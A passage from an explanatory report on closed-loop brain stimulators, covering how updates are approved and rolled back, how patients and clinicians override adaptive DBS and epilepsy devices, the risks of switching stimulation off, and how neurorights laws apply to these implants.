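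The main objection to approving changes in advance is that the FDA approves a version whose performance nobody has yet measured. If the maker followed the plan, the agency does not intend to review again whether the changes are adequate, so a weak test in the plan could let through a series of poor updates. The concern is serious for controllers because a new version changes the stimulation and therefore the brain signal that follows. It is less serious for software that sorts recordings, because the maker can compare the new version's answers with those of specialists.

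Releasing updates in stages would help with both problems. If a new version harmed one patient in 100, a first group of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one person it harmed. The maker could then stop before sending the update to 10,000 people, provided the harm appeared quickly and someone recognized it.

### Why an implant is hard to roll back

The maker of a phone app can often undo a bad update by republishing the previous version. FDA asks whether a plan includes criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable", but doesn't explain how to do this safely in an implant.

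The first obstacle to restoring an implant's earlier software is technical. The implant has to communicate reliably, keep or receive a copy of the old software, and convert any settings that the new version saved in a different form. Communication faults led to several Medtronic recalls, so reliable communication can't be assumed. If an installation failed and the implant stopped responding, the patient might need surgery.

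Even if the maker reinstalls the old controller correctly, the patient may have changed in the meantime. Suppose the woman uses a new controller for six months and her neurologist cuts her levodopa by a quarter because stimulation is controlling her symptoms better. The maker then discovers a fault and restores the dual-threshold rule with its old settings. Her lower limit of 2.2 mA was enough with the full drug dose but may now be too low. Her disease may also have progressed, and her old thresholds may no longer fit her beta power. Her brain might also have adapted to the new stimulation pattern, although there is little evidence on how much this happens or how long it would take to reverse.

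A continuously learning algorithm may have no obvious version to restore. Each patient's version would be different, and a fault that developed gradually might already be present in last month's copy. The maker would need to save dated copies along with records of symptoms and medication, so that a clinician could look for the last version that worked well.

A clinic should therefore treat a rollback as a new programming session and check the limits and thresholds with the patient on and off medication. Until that visit, continuous DBS may be safer than the old adaptive settings. Percept patients can already pause adaptive control and return to a fixed amplitude, but a clinician chose that amplitude in advance, so it may also be out of date if the drug dose has changed.

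## Who can override the device, and when does override fail?

Patients and clinicians can both override a closed-loop stimulator, but this works only if someone notices the fault, judges it correctly, acts in time and has a safe state to switch to. Patients are good at catching sudden, unpleasant effects but bad at catching changes that they can't feel, that resemble their illness, or that alter their own mood. Switching the device off isn't always safe, because a few people with Parkinson's disease become dangerously ill when deep brain stimulation stops.

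### What each control can do

Patients using Medtronic's adaptive DBS can pause automatic control, but FDA stresses that pausing only returns the device to its preset fixed amplitude and does not turn stimulation off. A patient who presses pause to stop an unpleasant jolt could therefore still receive stimulation.

Epilepsy patients can override their stimulators with a magnet. According to NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025), holding the magnet over the implant stops stimulation for as long as it stays there, and swiping it saves a recording of brain activity. Holding a magnet over a vagus nerve stimulator (VNS) also stops stimulation, but a swipe delivers an extra dose, which lasts 7 to 60 seconds according to LivaNova's *VNS Therapy® Magnet*. Some people have both devices, so their families have to remember what each movement does on each one. Brown and colleagues found no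 report of one device's magnet affecting the other among their 64 patients.

| Control | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's programmer, adaptive DBS | Pause automatic control, adjust stimulation within set limits, turn it off | Change the limits or thresholds, or work when it can't connect to the implant |
| Magnet, RNS | Stop stimulation while held in place, save a recording | Keep stimulation off after it is removed, or stop it at all if the doctor has disabled this feature |
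| Magnet, VNS | Stop stimulation while held in place, give an extra dose | Change the regular schedule or turn off the heart-rate trigger |
| Clinician's programmer | Change the limits, thresholds and mode, and turn off automatic control | Help between visits, unless the system allows remote programming |
| Remote programming, on some systems | Let a clinician change settings during a video call | Work without an internet connection, the patient's own equipment and an available clinician |

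Abbott has offered remote programming of its DBS implants in the United States since 2021. The RNS patient's home monitor only collects recordings and sends them to a database, and the doctor then adjusts the settings at an office visit.

Under their labeling, both Medtronic's DBS system and the RNS device are contraindicated for people who can't operate the patient equipment and have nobody to help them. But a patient who can operate a programmer may not use it at the right moment, and many patients use theirs once a month or less.

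The four conditions form a chain, so the chance that an override works is

P(notice) × P(judge correctly) × P(act in time) × P(safe state),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95, the result is about 27%. Making the safe state perfect would raise it only to 28%, while raising the chance of noticing to 0.9 would bring it to 48%. A better off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is a problem.

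### Noticing the fault

Many patients can feel vagus nerve stimulation, so they can often tell when the device is active. In Brown and colleagues' series, 30% reported side effects from stimulation, most often a change in the voice. For people whose automatic stimulation starts during exercise, LivaNova's *Brief Summary of Safety Information for the VNS Therapy™ System* (2025) suggests asking a doctor about using the magnet then or turning the automatic feature off. This is close to an ideal case for patient override, since a runner knows she is running and can feel that her throat has tightened.

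RNS patients have much less information about what their device is doing. NeuroPace tells them that they should not feel the stimulation and may not be aware of a fault unless their seizures become more frequent or severe. NeuroPace also warns in the manual that radio-frequency identification scanners, found in shops, libraries and airports, can produce signals that the implant detects as brain activity, and that it may stimulate in response. Patients would probably not notice this stimulation, since they don't normally feel it.

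In adaptive DBS, patients can feel the effects of an error without recognizing it, because too little or too much stimulation can feel like the changes that occur as levodopa doses take effect and wear off. A patient whose controller stays at its lower limit every afternoon might reasonably conclude that the disease has progressed and ask for more medication.

FDA warns that automatic control can also hide a patient's decline, because the device may hold a measured variable steady by changing the treatment. Suppose a woman's levodopa gradually becomes less effective and her controller spends more hours each day near its upper limit. She may feel much the same for months, until the controller can't compensate any further. A chart of those hours would reveal the trend earlier than her symptoms would.

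Alerts can help only if most of them are worth reading. Suppose a fault affects the controller on one day in 100, and an alert catches 90% of the bad days but goes off on 5% of the good ones. The patient would get about 21 alerts a year, of which about three would be real. Many people would soon stop checking them. The device could instead send ambiguous warnings to the clinic and alert the patient only when she needs to do something.

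### When stimulation affects judgment

The device may have altered the judgment of the person who notices a change. FDA's list of possible adverse effects for Medtronic's system includes depression, suicidal thoughts, euphoria, disinhibition, irritability and delusions. The list is the same for adaptive and continuous DBS, so it is not evidence that automatic control makes these known risks worse. ADAPT-PD provides little evidence on that question, partly because it excluded people who scored above 25 on a standard 63-point depression questionnaire.

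A Dutch case shows how hard the choice can be. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease whose DBS restored his movement but made him manic. His doctors couldn't find settings that treated one problem without causing the other. They turned the stimulator off, judged him competent in that state and asked him what he wanted. He chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital, rather than be clear-headed and severely disabled in a nursing home.

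If the doctors had asked him while he was manic, they could not have known whether his answer was his own or an effect of the treatment. Asking him with stimulation off was reasonable but not neutral, because a person who can barely move may also judge the options differently from someone who can move freely.

Patients can also want more stimulation than their doctors think wise. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, discusses a man who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He became happier as the clinician raised the voltage, until the feeling overwhelmed him. He later asked for slightly more stimulation than his treatment required so that he could feel a little happier, and the doctor refused. If his patient programmer had allowed the increase, he could have made it without the doctor's agreement.

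Both men had continuous DBS at settings a clinician had chosen. With an adaptive controller, mood might rise and fall with the amplitude, and a patient who was elated at home could be calm by the time he reached the clinic. No published case shows this, but the possibility is a good reason to record amplitude and mood together.

Closed-loop treatment of depression is partly meant to change the patient's judgment. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos and colleagues, 2021) describes a woman who received an RNS implant after other treatments had failed to relieve her severe depression. The device monitored her amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, for a pattern of activity and responded with short bursts of stimulation in a region linked to reward. Her depression improved quickly and later went into remission. Results from one patient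 can't show how often such a controller would fail.

If such a device stopped working, the patient would have to recognize a relapse while becoming depressed, and depression can make seeking help feel pointless. A brain signal might provide independent evidence of a relapse. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), Alagapan and colleagues followed ten people on continuous DBS and found a signal pattern that distinguished illness from stable recovery. In one patient who relapsed, the signal changed weeks before the relapse was clinically obvious. This is encouraging, but one relapse is very little evidence to base an alarm on.

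Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results in which stimulation connected to a brain circuit involved in depression was associated with improvement in people who had been very depressed beforehand, but with new depression in people who hadn't been. The comparison was between different people, so it doesn't show that a setting that helps someone while ill would harm the same person after recovery. If the setting did cause such harm, a controller tuned during a severe episode would need a new review once the patient was well.

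A patient's report should still prompt an inquiry, even if it can't always settle the question. Someone who has recovered from depression or can walk again has good reason to be happy, and their family may mistake that happiness for a side effect. The mismatch between patients' preferences and their diaries in ADAPT-PD could also mean the diaries missed something patients valued.

Before adaptive control begins, the patient and clinician could agree on what would count as a warning sign and who may act on it. The patient could name a relative who may call the clinic about sudden spending, gambling or sleeplessness, and could say whether the clinician may lower the stimulation over the patient's objections. This agreement would record the patient's wishes before stimulation could influence them, without removing the patient's legal rights.

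### Acting in time

The fast adaptive rule can move stimulation to its upper limit before a person could reach for a programmer. The slow rule leaves more time, but often not enough. If a patient needs three minutes to realize something is wrong and another minute to find and connect the programmer, stimulation with the default 2.5-minute ramp will have been at the limit for a minute and a half.

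A patient's override can therefore shorten an episode but usually can't prevent it. If a burst of movement artifacts would keep stimulation high for an hour, pausing after four minutes would avoid most of the excess but wouldn't lower the peak. Only the stimulation limits, or an automatic supervisor of the kind described earlier, can do that.

Patients have even less opportunity to override the device during a seizure. A person who loses awareness can't use a magnet, so LivaNova tells patients to carry theirs and to show family members how to use it. Someone like the RNS patient whose stimulation disrupted the understanding of speech might also be unable to follow instructions over the phone.

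Clinicians are slow to respond because of the time between visits. If visits are 90 days apart and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, it will last 45 days on average before the next visit. A weekly review of the device's data would cut that to three and a half days. NeuroPace recommends that patients collect their data at least once a day, and its newer home monitors upload the data automatically. But the delay also depends on how soon someone at the clinic reviews the data.

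People who supervise automation often miss its mistakes. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in aviation and other fields in which both experts and beginners checked automated systems too little and accepted wrong advice. Training did not reliably prevent these errors. Neurologists are probably susceptible too, especially when a controller has been right at every previous visit.

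Clinicians' skills can also fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop, and spotting a growth is a different skill from programming a stimulator.

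For adaptive DBS, the skill most at risk is finding a good fixed setting by hand. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous DBS as the default when there is no reliable signal, so clinics will still need people who can program it well. A clinic that treats mostly adaptive patients could maintain the skill by retesting each patient's fixed setting once or twice a year, which would also keep the fallback current.

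### When "off" is dangerous

An emergency control that stops stimulation can cause an emergency in someone who has had deep brain stimulation (DBS) for many years. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, part of a guideline from the German Society of Neurology, defines DBS withdrawal syndrome as a potentially life-threatening condition that begins hours to days after the stimulator fails. The patient becomes severely immobile and develops a fever, and the body loses control of automatic functions such as blood pressure. Muscle breakdown releases the enzyme creatine kinase into the blood. Changing the patient's medication is not enough, and recovery depends on restarting effective stimulation as soon as possible.

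DBS withdrawal syndrome is uncommon. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* covers 210 people with DBS, of whom 28 had a battery shutdown. Most of the 28 had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three developed severe withdrawal and needed intensive care. That is 1.4% of all patients and about 11% of those whose stimulation stopped. The second figure is more relevant to an off switch, but with only 28 shutdowns, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%. Levodopa dose before surgery did not predict who would be affected.

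*Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* lists patients who became ill after DBS stopped because of a flat battery, an infection or the stimulator being switched off. At least two cases were of the last kind, and both of those patients recovered after the stimulator was switched on again. Two men whose infected stimulators were never replaced died, as did a man who received a replacement late. These reports can't provide a death rate, because doctors tend to publish dramatic cases and the infections may have contributed to the deaths. But they suggest that a patient should not leave DBS off for days while waiting for an appointment.

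*Diagnosis and treatment of Parkinson's disease*, another German guideline, advises checking the battery every three to six months and identifying patients at particular risk. These patients also need clear instructions about the off button, which might tell them to use it to stop painful shocks but then call the clinic the same day.

Holding a magnet over an RNS implant for epilepsy pauses stimulation that might have stopped a seizure, but normal operation resumes when the magnet moves away. This protects patients who might forget to restart treatment. If the device has a lasting fault, however, the patient would have to keep holding the magnet there until a doctor could change the settings. LivaNova notes that some VNS patients tape the magnet in place.

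### Choosing the fallback setting

The two main alternatives to switching stimulation off are holding the last amplitude and returning to a fixed one that the patient has already tolerated. In the table, the woman from the earlier examples has limits of 2.2 and 2.7 mA and a tested fallback of 2.4 mA.

| Problem | Turn off | Hold the last amplitude | Return to 2.4 mA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking artifacts have raised stimulation from 2.2 to 2.7 mA | Ends the excess, but her symptoms return | Keeps the excess | Removes 0.3 of the extra 0.5 mA |
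| The signal fails overnight at 2.2 mA | Leaves her untreated in the morning | May be too little once she wakes | Gives a dose she is known to tolerate |
| A damaged wire causes shocks | Stops the shocks | Shocks continue | Shocks probably continue |
| Stimulation has made her manic | May relieve the mania, with a risk of withdrawal | Mania probably continues | May still be too much |

The fixed setting is the best default for a bad signal, the most common controller problem in the published cases. Holding the last amplitude works only if the device detects the fault before acting on it. It could suit an interruption of a few seconds, but after a longer one it might preserve the error that triggered the fallback. Turning stimulation off is the right choice when the electrical output itself is hurting the patient. For mania, neither button is adequate, and a clinician needs to lower the stimulation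 while observing the patient.

If a patient used continuous DBS before switching to adaptive control, her old continuous setting is a good candidate for the fallback because she lived with it for months. The setting can go out of date, so the clinic should check it whenever her medication changes. The clinic should also test it both before and after she takes a tablet, since the device could fail at either time.

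The change should be gradual unless the output is dangerous. At the woman's normal rate of 0.1 mA per minute, stimulation would take three minutes to fall from 2.7 to 2.4 mA. The programmer should then clearly show that automatic control has stopped. Otherwise, she might blame the next bad hour on a controller that is no longer running.

### How much control do patients want?

Not all patients want more control, and what they want can change. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner et al., 2021) reports interviews with 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three and six months afterward. Over that time, their desire to control the stimulator declined while their sense of control over their lives grew. These changes were not related to how much their movement had improved.

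People may want control of the device mainly as a way to control their lives, and care less about it once the treatment works. They may also have come to trust their clinicians, or found the programmer tiresome. The study used ordinary DBS, so it can't show how people would feel about a device that makes its own decisions, or how they would feel after it made a bad one.

People with psychiatric conditions may have other priorities. In *Brain-computer interface-based control of closed-loop brain stimulation*, Klein and colleagues (2016) asked patients who had received DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about closed-loop devices. The patients' main concerns included control over the device, whether their feelings would still be their own, the effect on their relationships, and what they could meaningfully consent to.

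These findings favour giving every patient a simple way to pause, and offering finer adjustments only to those who want them. The clinic can manage the settings for everyone else. Even rarely used controls are worth keeping, because a patient who goes a year without touching the programmer may still need it urgently.

### Remote access and security

Remote programming could shorten the wait for a clinician from weeks to hours, but any remote access might also be open to attackers. In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Marin and colleagues reverse-engineered the radio protocol of one older commercial neurostimulator and showed in the laboratory that a nearby attacker could send it commands.

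A paramedic or relative can use a magnet in an emergency without a password. The magnet works only at very close range, which limits misuse. Even so, LivaNova warns that strong magnets in phones, tablet covers and smart watches can make a vagus nerve stimulator start suddenly if they come within 20 cm of the chest. The RNS system also relies partly on distance for protection, because its wand has to be within about an inch of the implant. NeuroPace adds encryption and allows the home monitor to run only its own software.

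Overly strict security can obstruct a rescue. For example, a patient may arrive unconscious at a hospital that has neither her password nor the right programming device. One solution is to make the safest command the easiest to give. Anyone next to the patient could trigger the tested fallback, while raising a stimulation limit would require an authenticated clinician and the patient's confirmation. A remote "off" command should also have strong protection, because withdrawing stimulation could be as harmful as delivering too much current.

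### Dividing the decisions

Each decision should go to whoever can meet all four conditions for it. The automatic supervisor is fast and runs continuously, but it has access only to what the device measures. The patient knows how she feels and is always present. The clinician can compare the signal, symptoms and medication, but usually does so after a delay.

| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
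|---|---|---|
| Block an amplitude outside the limits | Automatic supervisor | It has to happen within a fraction of a second and needs no medical judgment |
| Leave adaptive mode when the signal fails | Automatic supervisor | The patient can't see the signal |
| Pause adaptive mode because something feels wrong | Patient, or a helper she has chosen | The tested fallback makes a needless pause low in risk |
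| Turn stimulation off | Patient in an emergency, clinician for longer periods | Pain or shocks may need an immediate stop, but withdrawal can follow |
| Set the limits, thresholds and fallback | Clinician, with the patient | They depend on tests with and without medication and on which side effects she will accept |
| Respond to a change in mood or impulse control | Clinician, with the patient and someone who knows her well | The device may have affected her judgment |
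| Restart adaptive mode after an unexplained fault | Clinician, after checking the recordings | The signal may look normal again although its cause remains |

The last decision, when to restart automatic control, is the easiest to get wrong because patients and devices can both do it too soon. If walking artifacts caused the problem, the signal will look clean as soon as the woman sits down, and a supervisor that immediately restored adaptive mode would repeat the error on her next walk. The supervisor could restore adaptive mode by itself after a brief, well-understood interruption, such as a lost connection to the sensor, but stay on the fixed setting after a second unexplained fault in the same day. She would then lose the benefits of adaptation until the clinic reviewed the recording, which is acceptable if the fixed setting works well and the review takes days rather than months.

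## What would neurorights add?

The neurorights laws now in force would add little protection for someone with a closed-loop stimulator. Most of them cover the data that devices record from the brain but not the current they deliver to it. Broader proposals could require clearer consent to changes in mood or personality, although existing human rights and medical rules might achieve the same. None of the best-known lists of neurorights includes a duty to keep an implant working after its maker goes out of business or a trial ends.

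### The founding proposals

The idea of neurorights grew out of work in the early 2000s on "cognitive liberty". According to *On Neurorights*, the first advocates of cognitive liberty saw it as a fundamental right to control one's own consciousness. Two papers in 2017 produced the lists of neurorights that lawmakers and campaigners still use.

One came from Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, who discussed four rights:

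- Cognitive liberty, in the narrow sense they use, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy protects information about a person's brain from illegitimate access, including signals the person doesn't consciously control.
- Mental integrity protects people from unauthorized and harmful changes to their brain activity.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes that others make without consent.

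Mental integrity has the most exact definition. An action threatens it only if the action directly manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. An action can threaten psychological continuity without causing harm. Ienca and Andorno don't consider mental privacy or mental integrity necessarily absolute, and they leave possible exceptions to public debate.

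They apply both integrity and continuity to DBS. They would use mental integrity to protect patients from side effects out of proportion to the benefit, while acknowledging that DBS patients always give informed consent. But under their definition, stimulation with valid consent can't threaten mental integrity, however bad the side effects are. Continuity works better in their example, where a child finds a personality change caused by stimulation disturbing, but the child's legal representatives refuse to have the device removed because it relieves the symptoms.

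*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) set out the views of a group of neuroscientists, engineers, clinicians and ethicists. The group's four concerns were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. It wanted international treaties to include clauses, which it called "neurorights", protecting identity (bodily and mental integrity) and agency (the ability to choose one's actions).

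The group drew some of its evidence from the case of a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years and wondered whether his inappropriate remarks came from the device, the illness or himself. The group also complained that consent forms typically focus on the physical risks of surgery and neglect possible effects on mood, personality and sense of self.

Yuste's campaign later became the Neurorights Foundation, which lists five neurorights: mental privacy, identity, agency, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. Its wording has softened since an earlier version, quoted in *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022), that called for boundaries to stop technology from "disrupting the sense of self". The current version gives individuals the ability to control their own sense of self, which leaves room for a patient who welcomes a change. The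 Foundation now also says that neurorights "are not new human rights" and can come from existing treaties or new interpretations of them.

### Data from the brain or stimulation into it?

The table covers the main laws and official texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Data taken from the brain | Stimulation put into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since October 2021 | Protected | Brain activity itself protected, with details left to legislation |
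| Colorado's privacy law | In force since August 2024 | Covered when companies use it for identification | Not covered |
| California's privacy law | In force since January 2025 | Covered, for the whole nervous system | Not covered |
| Montana's genetic and neural privacy law | In force since October 2025 | Covered, for the whole nervous system | Not covered |
| Connecticut's privacy law | In force since July 2026 | Covered, for the brain and spinal cord only | Not covered |
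| US MIND Act | A bill in committee | Would order a study | Includes implants, but focuses on their data |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in November 2025, not binding | Covered | Covered, including deep brain stimulation |

Chile's amendment goes furthest among the binding texts. It requires scientific and technological development to respect physical and psychological integrity, and it obliges lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* links the amendment to the reception of the 2017 proposals. A device that altered someone's brain activity without consent could violate the amendment even if it recorded nothing.

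However, the best-known case under the amendment was about data. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the reform, sued the US company Emotiv over a headset that records brain waves. Emotiv had stored his recordings in its cloud, and he argued that it did not protect them properly. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to review the headset. The Court relied on the constitution's older guarantee of privacy as well as the amended clause, so the ruling doesn't show that Girardi needed the new right to win. It also doesn't show how the Court would treat a medical implant that a patient had agreed to.

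In the United States, Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* (2025) describes the four state laws as concerned with collecting, using and disclosing neural data. Their definitions of neural data cover some stimulators better than others. Connecticut's can include spinal cord recordings but not recordings from a nerve in the arm. A vagus nerve stimulator that responds to a racing heart stimulates a nerve automatically but may collect no neural data. The state laws also generally exempt health records covered by federal medical privacy rules, so they often won't apply to a neurologist's copy of a patient's recordings.

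More state rules may follow, again about data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found many neural data proposals early in the year, and Johnson's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported on a dispute in California over brain data at work.

Three senators introduced the MIND Act, the *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on September 29, 2025. It would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study gaps in existing law and recommend rules, according to Inside Privacy (2025). Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) notes that the bill includes implants and responds to worries about technology that can "read and write" to the mind. But the bill defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system, which covers reading but not writing. Antonopoulos,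 in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the FTC can't directly regulate medical devices. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

The UNESCO recommendation has the widest reach and the least force. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains that it covers technology from design to disposal but isn't legally binding. A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the UK picks out several provisions that matter for stimulation:

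- It prohibits explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology, with special attention to children, older people, and people with disabilities or mental health conditions.
- It supports free and informed decisions about one's own nervous system and mental health.
- It asks governments to prevent harm and manipulation by consumer products, especially devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system.
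- It asks them to address the ethical questions that "closed-loop environments" raise.

The brochure places the last provision in its section on consumer products, next to recommender systems and marketing during sleep, so it probably refers to games and media that respond to a user's brain signals, although the wording also seems to fit adaptive DBS. A UNESCO official, Ms. Feinholz, told UN News (2025) that "humans have to be in the loop" and that people need redress. If governments applied that phrase literally to adaptive stimulators, they would ban the automatic adjustment that defines these devices. Having a clinician set limits and review logs is a more realistic form of human control.

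Other recent texts show the same division. In October 2026 the UN Secretary-General reported on neurotechnology and called for a ban on its coercive and abusive uses. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes the report as mainly about justice systems. The same month, LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* covered policy advice on data. The EU's AI Act has banned some harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces, but the ban doesn't cover lawful medical treatment. The text closest to a clinician's decisions is the Declaration of Sydney, which a neurosurgery conference ratified in February 2026. NeuroNews' *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device* uses it to ask who designed an implant's algorithm and who can change it.

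Most enacted neurorights rules concern data, with Chile as the main exception. Lawmakers had some reason to start with data, where there were fewest rules. Medical regulators already review devices that stimulate the brain, whereas a company can sell a recording headset for games or relaxation without medical approval.

### A change of mood within the approved limits

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples becomes elated whenever her adaptive stimulator stays at 2.7 mA for an afternoon, and she spends money she can't afford to spend. The device is following its approved rule within the limits set by her neurologist, who tested 2.7 mA during a short visit for its effect on movement. Her consent form describes the surgery in detail but mentions mood changes in one line.

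Device law required the maker to disclose known risks, and consent law required the neurologist to explain the important ones and respect the patient's decision to stop. The table shows what each neuroright could add.

| Right | What it could require in her case | How much is new |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Nobody may pressure her to stay on adaptive control | Little, since a competent patient can already refuse treatment |
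| Mental privacy | The maker asks before using her recordings or mood ratings for another purpose | Something, where health privacy rules don't cover the maker |
| Mental integrity | The clinic checks that harm to her mood stays in proportion to the benefit | A continuing check on her own case, whereas approval weighs benefits across many patients |
| Psychological continuity, or identity | The clinic asks beforehand which changes in mood and personality she would accept | Potentially the most, because it applies even if she feels no harm |
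| Agency | She knows when automatic control is on and has a safe way to pause it | Little, since patients can already pause it |
| Protection from bias | The maker tests the controller on people like her | Little, since the FDA already asks for this |
| Fair access to augmentation | Nothing, because this is treatment | None |

The stimulator manipulates the patient's neural signals and the spending harms her, which meets two of the three conditions for a threat to mental integrity. The third is lack of consent, which isn't met if she understood and accepted the risk of elation. If nobody explained that risk properly, she may have a neurorights claim, but ordinary consent law would probably give her one too.

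Now suppose she enjoys the elation and spends nothing. The right to mental integrity no longer applies, because there is no harm, but the right to psychological continuity might. That right is hard to apply because successful treatment for depression also changes a person's habitual thoughts and preferences, and the patient wants this. To protect continuity, a clinic has to find out which changes the patient agreed to rather than prevent every change.

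The rights can also conflict. Recording her mood alongside the stimulation amplitude could reveal the elation early and help protect her identity, but it would also create a detailed record of her mental life.

### When a device learns beyond what the patient agreed to

*Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A hypothetical patient, X, agrees to an implant with a self-learning algorithm that is supposed to treat her depression in roughly the way her antidepressants did. After several months, the algorithm starts to stimulate reward circuits instead. This prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive.

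Tesink and colleagues argue that a patient who agrees to a self-adjusting device has not agreed to everything it might do. They compare a device that exceeds the patient's consent to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst but also performs a second, non-urgent procedure while the patient is unconscious. The comparison is convincing for a switch to a different brain circuit but much weaker for a change from 2.4 to 2.5 mA, because adaptive DBS patients have agreed to small adjustments like that. Current adaptive DBS also can't do what patient X's device does, because the clinician chooses the electrode contacts.

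It is less clear who would have violated patient X's rights. Normally, only a moral agent, someone who can act according to moral rules, can violate rights. The doctor did not choose the new stimulation, and the designer could not predict it. Tesink and colleagues therefore consider whether the device itself could be a minimal moral agent, though they acknowledge that many philosophers disagree because a machine may lack consciousness.

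Even then, they suggest, whether a device can violate a patient's rights depends on how closely the two are connected. It can if they are separate agents, but not if the device has become part of the patient's own agency, because people generally don't hold rights against themselves. That is a good reason not to base a law on this distinction, since it would give patients the least protection from the devices that influence them most deeply.

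A law could avoid the puzzle by giving the duties to people. The maker would have to define which circuits, amplitudes and goals the algorithm may choose, and the clinic would have to obtain new consent before going beyond those limits. Consent would cover the limits rather than each adjustment. Asking for consent to every adjustment would defeat the purpose of a closed loop, and Tesink and colleagues note that waiting for a doctor's approval could be harmful when a device has to stop a seizure.

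For the woman with Parkinson's disease, a better consent discussion would cover the mood effects seen at both stimulation limits and the fact that the device moves between those limits without her approval. It would also make clear that she would need to consent again to a new target, a new goal such as treating mood, or a learning algorithm. The clinic should repeat the discussion after a few months. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review of the ethics literature, treats consent as a continuing process, partly because treatment may alter the brain processes a person needs to give consent.

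### The case against new rights

Hospitals and regulators could require all of this without a new human right, which is Bublitz's main criticism of neurorights. Human rights are deliberately general so that courts can apply them to unforeseen technology. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, already protects mental integrity. Bublitz thinks anyone proposing a new right should first show where current law fails, and he finds it hard to identify a case that the proposed rights would decide differently.

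Ienca and Andorno reply that existing law treats mental integrity mainly as mental health and was not written to address direct changes to brain activity. An explicit right could also help a patient who would otherwise have to persuade a court to extend an existing one. But opinion seems to be moving towards Bublitz's position. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* reports that an advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council leans towards strengthening established rights, and the Neurorights Foundation no longer says it wants new ones. The remaining disagreement is largely about how explicitly to interpret existing rights.

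Bublitz also thinks the proposed rights are badly drafted. The Foundation's earlier right to free will would have protected people's decisions from "unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". Adaptive DBS adjusts stimulation without the patient's knowledge, so a strict reading might forbid a treatment the patient chose. According to *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, Ienca and Andorno argued that their four rights were precise enough to create legal duties. Legislation and court rulings make broad rights such as privacy more precise, but patients and device makers would face years of uncertainty in the meantime.

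Another objection is that every new right makes the others less special. Governments already fail to deliver many human rights, and a longer list may turn them into slogans. Bublitz adds that the prefix "neuro" exaggerates the importance of the technology. Some Parkinson's drugs can cause compulsive gambling, and it would be odd to give a patient a special right when a stimulator causes the same behavior but not when a tablet does. Unlike a tablet, a stimulator can change its output within minutes, and someone might gain access to it remotely. Those differences justify particular safeguards more clearly than they justify a separate human right.

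Neurorights pose the most concrete danger to treatment where they restrict data. Yuste and Goering propose that people should have to opt in before anyone shares their neural data, and that governments should restrict its sale as they restrict the sale of organs. Makers need recordings to improve artifact detectors. If people with severe dyskinesia rarely opted in, a detector might work worst for the patients who need it most. Yuste and Goering suggest federated learning as a partial solution, in which each device trains a model on its own data and shares only the model updates. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for rules based on how data are used, which could forbid an employer from exploiting a recording while still letting researchers study it.

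The critics have the better argument on whether patients with stimulators need new rights, but not on whether current practice is good enough. A consent form with only one line about mood is inadequate, whether or not that is called a human rights problem.

### When support for an implant ends

Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II, which gave some blind people limited vision by sending signals from a camera to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020, leaving users without reliable repairs or technical help. Like people with adaptive DBS, Argus II users depended on one company's parts, software and expertise, although their implant was not a closed-loop stimulator.

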